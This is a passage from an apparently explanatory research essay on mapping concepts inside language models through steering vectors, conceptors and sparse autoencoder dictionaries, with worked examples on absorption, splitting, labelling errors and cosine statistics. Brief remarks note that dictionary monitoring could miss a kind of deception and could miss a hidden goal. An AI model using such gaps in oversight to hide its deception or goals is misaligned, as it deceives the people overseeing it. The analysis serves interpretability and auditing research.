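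A weighted sum can still identify the day. Multiplying an activation by Tuesday's vector gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Tuesday. Hewitt therefore considers these rings milder exceptions than his own. A map could record the plane of the ring and an angle for each day, which takes less space than seven separate vectors. But the ring is hard to notice, because an algorithm that searches for Tuesday alone will return one vector, which won't show the plane.

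### Many vectors for one behaviour

Even if a vector keeps its meaning, other vectors may produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two vectors as observationally equivalent if adding either one gives the same output for every prompt and every coefficient. It treats v and 2v as the same direction, because halving the coefficient of 2v cancels the difference.

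For small pushes, a matrix J can approximate the blocks after the steered one, so adding εv changes the output by about εJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v₀ has no effect, and v + v₀ steers the same way as v. For example, suppose the output depends only on sadness, so that J is the single row (0.6, 0.8). The Boston vector w = (0.8, −0.6) then has no effect, so v and v + 10w produce the same change even though they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

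In a real model, J depends on the prompt, and the approximation gets worse as the push grows, so exact equivalence is probably less common than this example suggests. But a vector passes a steering benchmark if a judge can see the concept in the output, and many vectors that change the text in different ways can meet that standard.

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* gives an example from Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small Alibaba model whose activations have 2,048 numbers. The author generated 1,558 vectors, all at right angles to one another, to make the model write code. Later vectors shrank towards zero. The evidence comes mainly from reading sample outputs.

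The model might still have only one direction for code, because perpendicular vectors can each overlap slightly with the same direction. If 800 of them overlapped with it equally, each could have a cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector 30 units long would then push the model about one unit along the code direction and much further in directions that might have little effect. To test this explanation, researchers could remove one candidate direction from all 800 vectors and see whether the vectors still produced code.

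A vector that makes a model write code isn't necessarily the model's own vector for code. Two teams could publish different vectors for the same concept and both report perfect steering. A map would need a rule for deciding between them, such as choosing the shortest vector that works or requiring that removing the direction also removes the concept.

One name can also cover several things that a model represents separately. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering at the same strength while models either answered questionnaires about risk or made risky choices. They compared nine ways of extracting vectors in four open models, using two tasks and two questionnaires. The models' self-reports and choices depended on largely separate directions. An entry called "risk-taking" would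 therefore need at least two vectors, and testing a model only with questions would probably identify just the self-report vector.

### Storing a subspace

If a concept takes up several directions, a map can store them together. Postmus and Abreu (2024) proposed doing this with conceptors, matrices that describe a cloud of activations as an ellipsoid. To build one, researchers put N activations in the rows of a table X, then compute

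R = XᵀX / N and C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and α controls how much of the cloud C retains. Multiplying an activation by C keeps most of its components along directions where the cloud is large and shrinks the rest. If R has eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0.01 along three directions and α = 1, the conceptor keeps 90%, 50% and 1% of an activation's components along them.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 100 sentence pairs per concept and put both ends of each concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, in the same table. For sentiment in the two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions contained at least 95% of the difference-in-means vector, while ten directions from positive or negative sentences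 alone contained about 10% of it. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and for political leaning.

They conclude that a conceptor can achieve anything that adding the vector can, but that doesn't follow from the geometry. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a fixed vector are different operations, and C doesn't record which end of the concept is positive, because R is calculated without labels. The ten directions also include style and context, which help keep text fluent but make the entry less specific. The practical result is more persuasive, with 13% of outputs degenerate for conceptors and 58% for the additive methods.

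Conceptors also have rules for combining concepts. NOT is I − C, which suppresses the concept's directions, and AND keeps the directions that two concepts share. How well these rules work depends on how much the concepts overlap, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The overlap between sentiment and political leaning was about 0.19, which leaves little for AND to keep. For the narrower topics of abortion and LGBTQ rights, the overlap was about 0.50, and AND gave a more useful result. Combining the sentiment and political leaning conceptors might therefore do little to produce negative text about politics, even if each one works well.

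A subspace takes more storage than a vector. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a vector has 4,000 numbers and a full conceptor has 16 million. Two hundred sentences can determine at most 200 directions, so a compressed version needs about 800,000 numbers, or 200 times as many as the vector.

### Letting the context set the push

The alternative is to keep a vector but change how strongly it acts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, found this arrangement in an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to a small Qwen model. Astra had improved the model's mathematics by changing some of its weights, mainly to stop it from repeating itself. Wang and colleagues showed that the edit amounts to pushing activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. In its simplest form, this is

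h′ = h + ε(s·h)v

where the "sensing vector" s determines how strongly to push. If v stands for sadness and s for Boston, the model becomes sadder only to the extent that Boston is present. When the team trained s instead of using Astra's version, the edit worked better.

Several methods that Yang and colleagues tested go further. PSR, the family that includes A-PSR, learns a direction and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. ODESteer learns a curved function and follows its gradient in several small steps, so the direction can change along the way. In *MetaSteer*, both the strength and the direction depend on the prompt x and the concept c:

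h(x, c) ≈ h₀(x) + α(x, c) d(x, c)

where h₀ is the activation without steering. Jafari and colleagues averaged the resulting change over prompts and measured its cosine similarity to the difference-in-means vector for the same concept. The agreement varied between concepts. As they point out, a low value shows only that *MetaSteer* disagrees with that particular vector. Another fixed vector might still match, so these results can't show what share of concepts is nonlinear.

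The meaning of "strength" is also open to dispute. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues that steering needs two settings, one for how far to turn an activation towards the concept and one for the activation's length. Adding 3v to the activation (3, 1) from the earlier example turns it towards sadness but also lengthens it from 3.16 to 5.88, which might push it outside the range the model normally handles. Restoring the original length avoids that but reduces the Boston component from 1.8 to 0.97, so steering can weaken a concept even when its direction is perpendicular to the steering vector.

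More flexible methods also make it harder to say what a model represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when researchers match a network to a simpler algorithm without requiring the match to be linear. A sufficiently complicated function might find almost any concept in a network by doing most of the calculation itself. Assuming linearity may be wrong for some concepts, but it limits how much of the calculation the method can do.

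### What an entry would have to record

Every entry needs a tested range of strengths, because a good result at one coefficient doesn't show what the vector does at another. An entry also needs a context if the vector's effect reverses between prompts. The entry for risk-taking needs one too, to separate what a model says from what it does. Entries for days and months need a plane and an angle. Combinations of vectors need their own tests if someone intends to use them.

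The number of tests grows quickly. At 50 answers per concept, as in the tests of the 512, testing a million concepts would take 50 million answers. Testing every vector in 20 kinds of text, such as recipes, news and computer code, would take a billion. Testing a pair of concepts at ten coefficients each gives 100 combinations, so asking five questions per combination takes 500 answers. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to test. Even if each concept had only ten likely partners, there could be 10 million pairs, with 5 billion answers to generate and judge.

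Most of that work would be wasted on concepts that need only a plain vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) proposes a method called GRACE, which uses the geometry of the activations to diagnose why a concept may be difficult to steer before anyone searches for the best settings. With a check like this, researchers could reserve subspaces and context-dependent methods for the concepts that need them. The check would have to be reliable across many kinds of concept, since a vector whose meaning changes only at an untested strength would look like an easy case.

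## Where a list of a million concepts could come from

A targeted search finds only concepts that someone has already named. A million names could come from a language model, a reference work such as an encyclopedia, or the labels of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

### Writing the list in advance

Asking a language model for the list is the easiest option, since the same model could also write the prefixes, but it would repeat names. If it were equally likely to pick any of a million names each time, it would need about 14 million picks to produce them all. Real models favour common answers, so they would need more.

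Templates get around this. Combining a thousand nouns with a thousand attitudes gives a million names, including fear of buttons and pride in umbrellas. But the model may not store most of these combinations as separate concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's 2024 announcement, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

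An encyclopedia could supply a million concepts, since the English Wikipedia has several million articles. It would cover people, places and events well, but have little on tones of voice or ways of avoiding a question. A lexicon covers more moods and actions but few people or places. Both also contain many names that were rare in a given model's training data. Extraction returns a vector for those too, so more bad vectors have to be filtered out by the tests.

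Labels from a learned dictionary at least start from the model's own activations. *AxBench* took its 16,000 concepts from the labels for Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Jafari and colleagues trained *MetaSteer* on that list and its successor. They tested it on concepts held back from training, but these came from the same lists, so the test can't show how the method handles kinds of concept that the lists leave out.

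### Concepts nobody thought to name

Models represent some concepts that have no everyday word. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found entries that respond to a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains. Another entry responds when someone gives a cheerful but insincere answer to "How are you?" Both concepts are easy to understand once described, but few people would think to include them in a list of concepts.

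People can also have the right words and still look for the wrong concept. Researchers disagreed about whether Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, represents the board linearly. The first team had looked for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the model represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues use this case to argue for learned dictionaries, which don't require anyone to guess the concepts beforehand. Once researchers knew what to look for, though, they could have searched for it by name. Discovery can therefore be an alternative to a targeted search or supply the names for one.

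### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, computes a strength fᵢ for every entry in its dictionary, and uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many activations

The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when entry i is active. The vector dᵢ is the direction that the entry adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss. The first term of the loss measures how far ĥ is from h. The second term penalises active entries, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. λ sets the size of this penalty.

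Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and a dictionary has entries for sadness (0.6, 0.8), Boston (0.8, −0.6) and cookery (−1, 0). Suppose also that each eᵢ equals dᵢ, and that c and every bᵢ are zero. For the activation (3, 1), the strengths are 2.6 for sadness, 1.8 for Boston and max(0, −3) = 0 for cookery. Adding 2.6 times the sadness vector to 1.8 times the Boston vector gives (3, 1) exactly. For the activation (−2, 0), only cookery is active, with a strength of 2. Three entries can share two dimensions here because they are never all active together.

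With λ = 0.1, the penalty for (3, 1) is 0.1 × (2.6 + 1.8) = 0.44. Lowering both strengths by 0.05 creates an error of 0.005 but reduces the penalty to 0.43, so the loss falls to 0.435. Training therefore pushes strengths below their true values, a problem known as shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active entries instead of their strengths.

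### The dictionaries of 2024

Anthropic's team trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's team trained its largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Both teams counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

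| Model | Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live entries. Gao and colleagues had found that up to 90% of entries could die without countermeasures. They reduced the losses by starting each eᵢ in the same direction as dᵢ and by training dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error. The test for dead entries would also probably count a good entry for a very rare concept as dead, because a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million.

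None of these dictionaries captures everything in an activation. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. To test how much the missing part matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen block with the rebuilt ones. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the loss in prediction quality with the loss from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute because zeroing the activations harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

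Within the GPT-4 family, larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active entries.

### Finding out which concepts were missing

Templeton and colleagues checked their dictionaries against lists of things Claude was likely to know. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the last token. Claude then described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept or part of it.

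Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it appeared in text. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A dictionary with N live entries had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once every N tokens. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was about once every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an even chance of including a concept that appears once every billion tokens would require about a billion live entries.

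This means that finding rare concepts takes a lot of computation. The computation needed for training grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of tokens. If the tokens have to increase in proportion to the entries, as Templeton and colleagues expect, finding concepts that are ten times rarer takes a hundred times the computation. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of entries to the power of 0.65. At that rate, the computation would increase about 45-fold, but they expect the trend to break down in larger dictionaries.

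A concept without its own entry would not appear on a list of labels, but the rebuilt activation may still contain the information, because several general entries can identify a concept together, as in the New York example.

These tests also can't show how complete a dictionary is, because each one relies on a list of named concepts and can't reveal a missing concept that nobody had named. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts with an unambiguous single-word name so that they could count them in text. Gao and colleagues curated 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and looked for the single dictionary entry that did best on each. Larger dictionaries generally did better in tests on GPT-2, a small older model, but the team acknowledges that the method makes strong assumptions about which features are natural.

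### Wider coverage since 2025

The more recent public dictionaries cover more of each model, but with fewer entries at each block. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every block has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 entries, and four blocks in most models also have one of about a million. Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that span several blocks, and versions adapted to the chat-trained models. *Qwen-Scope*, which the Qwen team at Alibaba published in 2026, covers every block of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 entries, and almost none of the entries are dead.

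If the frequency rule found for Claude holds for Gemma, a dictionary with a million live entries would capture concepts that appear about once in a million tokens. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet captured concepts about twelve times rarer.

Adding up the entries across blocks gives larger totals. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters has 64 blocks with about 80,000 entries each, or about 5 million altogether. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the first Gemma Scope had more than 30 million entries across over 400 dictionaries. But these are not counts of distinct concepts, since one concept can have an entry at many blocks. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several blocks, they kept selecting entries with roughly the same meaning and had to develop a procedure to skip the duplicates.

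Google's team has "deprioritized" basic research on these tools, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, though McDougall and colleagues hope the dictionaries will still be useful to others. The team is now more interested in applying them to problems such as strange model behaviour than in designing new kinds of autoencoder.

### Splitting and absorption

The extra entries in a larger dictionary can be new concepts, finer divisions of concepts in a smaller dictionary, or a mix of the two. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearest entries in the smallest.

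The loss does not determine where the dividing should stop. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible direction and so rebuild every activation from a single entry. It would have no error but would reveal nothing about the model's structure. Leask and colleagues (2025) conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a fixed set of basic concepts that larger dictionaries would converge to.

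The problem is easy to see with concepts that form a curve or a ring, like the days of the week. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies such shapes. A dictionary could cover a ring with seven entries, or with seventy that each cover a shorter arc. Using seventy would rebuild points on the ring more accurately, even though all the entries would describe the same ring.

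The penalty on active entries works against keeping the general entry intact beside the specific ones. If it did stay intact, splitting might be harmless. Suppose the model represents "city" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the city is Cairo. A text about a city without its own entry gives (1, 0), and a text about Cairo gives (1, 1). With entries for "city" and "Cairo" along those two directions, the Cairo text needs both, each with a strength of 1. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2.

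Changing the Cairo entry to (0.71, 0.71) improves the dictionary. That entry then rebuilds (1, 1) by itself, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 0.14, so the "city" entry no longer needs to be active for Cairo. Setting the "city" entry's e to (1, −1) keeps it inactive for Cairo but active for the other city, which makes it an entry for cities other than Cairo.

This is called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for absorption* (2024). It is a particular problem for monitoring. The texts that activate the "city" entry most strongly would all be about cities, so its label would look correct, but anyone using it to detect cities would miss Cairo. An entry for deception could likewise miss a common type of deception that had its own entry.

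The same incentive can merge unrelated concepts. In the earlier example, a single entry for "sad and about Boston", pointing along (3, 1), would rebuild that activation with a strength of 3.16 instead of a combined 4.4. If sadness and Boston often appeared together, training might favor such an entry. Researchers have seen this happen in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues say it is an open question whether it happens in real ones.

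### Different starting points

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose report this finding in "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", which *Aligned Training* (2026) cites.

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the model and the block. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for five seeds at two blocks in each of several models. With standard training, the average share of entries that two dictionaries shared ranged from about 6% to about 71%. Even at 71%, two dictionaries of a million entries would differ in about 290,000 of them.

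One explanation is that each dictionary catches a different part of a much larger set of concepts. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two dictionaries of a million entries shared 71% of them, the same calculation would put the total at about 1.4 million concepts. If they shared only 6%, the total would be nearly 17 million. Common concepts are easier to catch, so these estimates would tend to be too low.

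The other explanation is that there is no fixed set to find and each dictionary divides the same activations in its own way, which would make the calculation meaningless. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by training many dictionaries and checking whether new ones eventually stop adding unfamiliar entries.

A more practical response is to keep only the entries that recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the crowding around an entry helps predict whether it will recur. The study trained nine dictionaries of 8,192 entries on a model with 70 million parameters, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. *Aligned Training* instead proposes changing the training method to make dictionaries more consistent.

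Stability would make a published list easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't prove that the entries match the model's own concepts. The penalty favors absorbing Cairo in every dictionary trained with it, so a "city" entry that leaves out Cairo could recur with every seed.

### Labels written by language models

A dictionary entry starts out as a number and a direction. To name it, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what the texts have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) shows the resulting labels for 16,384 Gemma Scope entries. Many concern programming, which probably reflects the training text. A concept list taken from these labels would have the same bias toward programming.

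To score a label, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model the label and a shuffled set of texts, and asked it to pick out the texts that activate the entry. Entries that were active less often tended to get better scores. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the activating text matched the description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Randomly chosen entries scored much better than individual neurons.

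Both tests can score a label too highly when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active. Suppose a feature responds to 10 of every 100 uses of "stop" and nowhere else. The label "stop" would have a recall of 100%, because it covers every activation, but a precision of only 10%. A test that compares activating texts with random ones would hardly detect the low precision, since few random texts contain "stop". It would need texts that contain "stop" but leave the feature inactive.

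According to Gao and colleagues, this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the entries become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a method that describes each entry as a set of word patterns. One example had 97% precision and 56% recall, while another had 6% precision and 5% recall. They report that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning.

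*AxBench* gives some idea of how far published labels can mislead. It took its concepts from those labels, yet in the detection test the entries with the labels did far worse than entries chosen using the training examples. A different entry often fitted a label better than the one the label was written for, though the gap might be smaller with ordinary text, since a language model wrote the benchmark's texts.

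A label may also be accurate only for the kind of text it was based on. Anthropic found that its Golden Gate Bridge entry responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and to a picture of it, but other entries may be less consistent. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels hold across languages, scripts and rewordings, mainly using the public dictionaries and labels for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A map maker would need a similar check before using an English label to monitor conversations in Hindi.

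Wrong labels do less harm when only the names are needed. If a feature for "don't stop" is labelled "stop", a targeted search can still use prompts about stopping to extract a good vector for "stop". The map then gains a valid concept but misses "don't stop", the concept the feature represented. Concepts that have no word for them are especially likely to be lost this way, because a labelling model will usually describe them with the nearest familiar idea.

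### Using a dictionary that isn't an inventory

People who build dictionaries can reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be canonical to be useful. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes several practical uses. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the dictionary entries by how active they were on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. The team also used dictionary entries to discourage unwanted language switching during training and to classify toxic text in several languages.

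None of this requires a single correct dictionary. If another dictionary had split the Chinese entry in two, the team could have suppressed both. Researchers also don't have to rely entirely on labels, because they can choose entries by comparing how active each one is on two sets of examples.

Templeton and colleagues also argue that a dictionary can save effort. Training it once yields millions of entries, and finding a relevant one usually takes only a few prompts, while a targeted search may need a new data set for every concept. In a few case studies, they also tried difference in means, and most of the resulting vectors failed to steer Claude as intended, even where a dictionary entry had succeeded. But they had only a handful of examples per concept, whereas Davarmanesh and colleagues used 400 prompts. Templeton and colleagues say the result may apply only when examples are scarce.

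The reply is convincing for tasks like fixing the Chinese answer, where success is easy to check. It doesn't support claims about how many concepts a model has, because the count changes with the size of the dictionary. It also doesn't support claims that a concept is absent. If an auditor searched a dictionary for a hidden goal and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the model had none, because the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked about 40% of the London boroughs.

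A list for a targeted search could combine the sources, using an encyclopedia for rare people and places and dictionary labels for patterns that nobody would think to list. Someone would still have to remove duplicates and decide whether San Francisco should be one concept or eleven. The model's activations don't determine the right number, so the choice would have to depend on what the map is for.

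## Measuring relationships between concepts

Davarmanesh and colleagues hope to understand the relationships among millions of concepts, which a list of concepts with a tested vector for each would not show. "Relationship" can mean at least four things, and researchers measure each differently.

### Boston, Massachusetts and fear of flying

Similarity is the angle between two concept vectors. Researchers usually report its cosine,

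cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Anyone who has the vectors can compute it without running the model again.

Two concepts co-occur when both are active on the same text. Suppose that in a million texts, Boston is active in 1,000, Massachusetts in 2,000 and both in 400. If the two were independent, they would co-occur in about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 texts, so they co-occur 200 times as often as expected by chance. Suppose also that fear of flying is active in 500 texts, five of which also activate Boston. That is ten times the rate expected by chance, perhaps because of stories about Boston's airport.

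In a hierarchy, one concept contains another, either as a kind (Boston is a city) or as a part (Boston is in Massachusetts). Cosines and co-occurrence counts are the same in both directions, so they cannot show which concept contains the other. Conditional shares can differ by direction. Here 40% of the Boston texts activate Massachusetts, and 20% of the Massachusetts texts activate Boston. But the first share would be 100% if activity followed containment. Conditional shares are even less reliable in learned dictionaries, because absorption can leave the entry for "city" inactive on texts about Cairo. The entries for "city" and "Cairo" would then never co-occur, even though Cairo is a city.

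Causal influence means that changing one concept changes another, or changes what the model does with it. Suppose a model reads that Ana lives in Boston and is afraid of flying, and is asked how she should get to New York. Removing the concept of fear of flying from the activations might change the answer from the train to a plane, while removing the concept of Massachusetts would probably change nothing. The table compares invented but plausible results.

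| | Boston and Massachusetts | Boston and fear of flying |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | cosine of 0.6 | cosine of 0.01 |
| Co-occurrence | 200 times chance | 10 times chance |
| Hierarchy | Massachusetts contains Boston | none |
| Causal influence on Ana's route | none | decides between train and plane |

A map that connected concepts by similarity would link Boston to Massachusetts but miss Ana's fear of flying, which determines how she travels. If the question were which state's law covers her lease, the relevant concept would be Massachusetts instead.

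The studies of the 512 concepts produced vectors, locations and steering scores, but their main results do not include angles between concepts, co-occurrence, hierarchies or causal links. Beaglehole and colleagues added vectors together, but this tests whether one answer can express two concepts, not how the model relates them. The measurements below all come from other sets of concepts.

### How large a cosine chance can produce

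In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. The activations of Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.011.

A large map has so many pairs that some of them will be much closer than that. The largest of N independent random cosines is slightly below

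√(2 ln N / d)

A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, so the largest cosine among them would be about 0.08, or seven times the typical size. Any one direction would have a cosine of about 0.05 with its nearest neighbour. Every entry on a map therefore has a nearest neighbour, even if the two concepts are unrelated.

These figures suggest a simple rule, which is to ignore any cosine below about 0.08. Real concept vectors show why the rule doesn't work.

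### What 500 measured vectors have in common

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether models can report when researchers add a concept vector to their activations. The researchers extracted vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread, justice and orchids, from Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 numbers. The cosines between these vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281.

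Cosines between random directions in the same space would have a standard deviation of 0.014, about a twentieth of the measured one, and the largest among the 124,750 pairs would be about 0.06. If the measured cosines roughly follow a bell curve, more than 80% of them lie outside the range from −0.06 to 0.06. A test against random directions would therefore classify most pairs of concepts as related, including many that no one would consider related. The measured standard deviation is about what random directions would have in a space of 13 dimensions.

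Shared prompt wording is one possible cause. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation for 100 ordinary nouns. This removes whatever the wording adds equally to every prompt. The subtraction seems to have worked, because any remaining offset would raise all the cosines, and their mean is close to zero. The average cosine is roughly the squared length of the average vector, so a common offset accounts for only about 3% of the vectors' squared length.

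The prompt's wording could still affect some concepts differently from others. "Tell me about garlic" calls for facts, while "tell me about irony" calls for a definition and examples. The activation at the last token before the reply may reflect the kind of answer the model is about to write. Garlic and thunderstorms could then have similar vectors because both call for factual answers.

Some evidence supports a common component of this sort. The direction along which the 500 vectors vary most accounts for 18.4% of their variance, compared with about 0.2% for each direction if the vectors were all perpendicular. A closely matching direction favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Prompts about code, concrete objects and science fall towards the first end, and prompts about abstract concepts towards the second.

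This component explains only a small part of the spread. Removing it from every vector would lower the standard deviation from 0.28 to roughly 0.26, assuming each vector loses the same share of its length. The rest must come from other shared directions. Some of these probably reflect meaning, since 450 of the concepts came from 20 semantic categories, and the vectors for two animals should be closer than those for an animal and a building. The published mean and standard deviation aren't enough to tell how much of the spread comes from meaning. To find out, researchers could repeat the extraction with several differently worded prompts, then compare pairs within each category with pairs from different categories.

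The vectors for the 512 concepts might share a larger component if they include a general tendency to role-play. If role-play made up half of each vector's squared length, the vectors for two fears with nothing else in common would have a cosine of 0.5. A fair test of whether fear of flying is close to fear of heights would compare their cosine with the cosines of other pairs of fears.

Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate, which training doesn't determine. Suppose two of the vectors that a model uses to score tokens are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular and so have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first number in every token vector and dividing the first number in every final activation by three leaves all the scores the same, so the model produces the same text. But the two vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

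*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training does not determine the ordinary angles between concept vectors, yet unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 still tend to have nearly perpendicular token vectors. The paper suggests this is because a concept's activation vector must match its own token vector strongly and those of other concepts weakly. Ordinary cosines are therefore informative in practice, though this isn't guaranteed.

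### Changing the token, the block or the algorithm

If two concepts are close only at one token, or only with one extraction method, their closeness may reflect the method more than the model. The best evidence on this comes from *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Kozlowski and Boutyline studied 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in a 3-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They obtained an axis for each scale by averaging the differences between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible".

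They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on the same scales. If people who call a word beautiful also tend to call it soft, those two scales correlate in the survey. In both models, the cosines between the axes closely tracked these correlations. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

Kozlowski and Boutyline built each word's vector from four prompts, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt. The four prompts performed similarly, and using only the last token gave consistent results. This is encouraging, but each axis averages over 20 words and four prompts, which removes much of the noise that would remain in a single concept vector. The results could also still agree with the survey if the cosines for particular pairs changed.

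There is less evidence about blocks. Kozlowski and Boutyline used block 8 in the smaller model and block 40 in the larger, because the structure emerged clearly at different depths. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a self-published study, extracted vectors for 171 emotions at 11 blocks of Google's Gemma 4 31B, from block 5 to block 55. It extends *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model. At every block studied in Gemma, the main axis, from unpleasant to pleasant, accounted for between 32% and 39% of the variance. The overall pattern was therefore stable, but the distance between two particular emotions, such as "afraid" and "ashamed", could still change from one block to the next.

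The effect of the choice of algorithm is harder to assess, because none of these studies compares the full set of cosines from one algorithm with the set from another. Shukla's experiment with 950 concepts suggests that different algorithms can find different vectors for the same concept, but the relationships between concepts might still be the same. For example, if a second algorithm rotated the vectors for Boston and Massachusetts in the same way, the angle between them would not change.

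Attention-guided extraction can take the vectors for different concepts from different tokens, which complicates comparisons between them. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that their rule mostly chose the opening marker for fears, and the closing marker or the line break for moods. The cosine between the vectors for fear of flying and sadness could therefore partly measure the difference between two formatting tokens. Someone comparing the 512 vectors would need to take them all from the same token, even though this would give some concepts worse vectors.

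The missing check would take fairly little work, since the 512 concepts form 130,816 pairs and Davarmanesh and colleagues have released their data and code. Researchers could extract the vectors with difference in means and again with RFM, compute the cosine of every pair under each method, and see how well the two lists agree. They could compare two blocks or two tokens in the same way.

### Neighbourhoods and global maps

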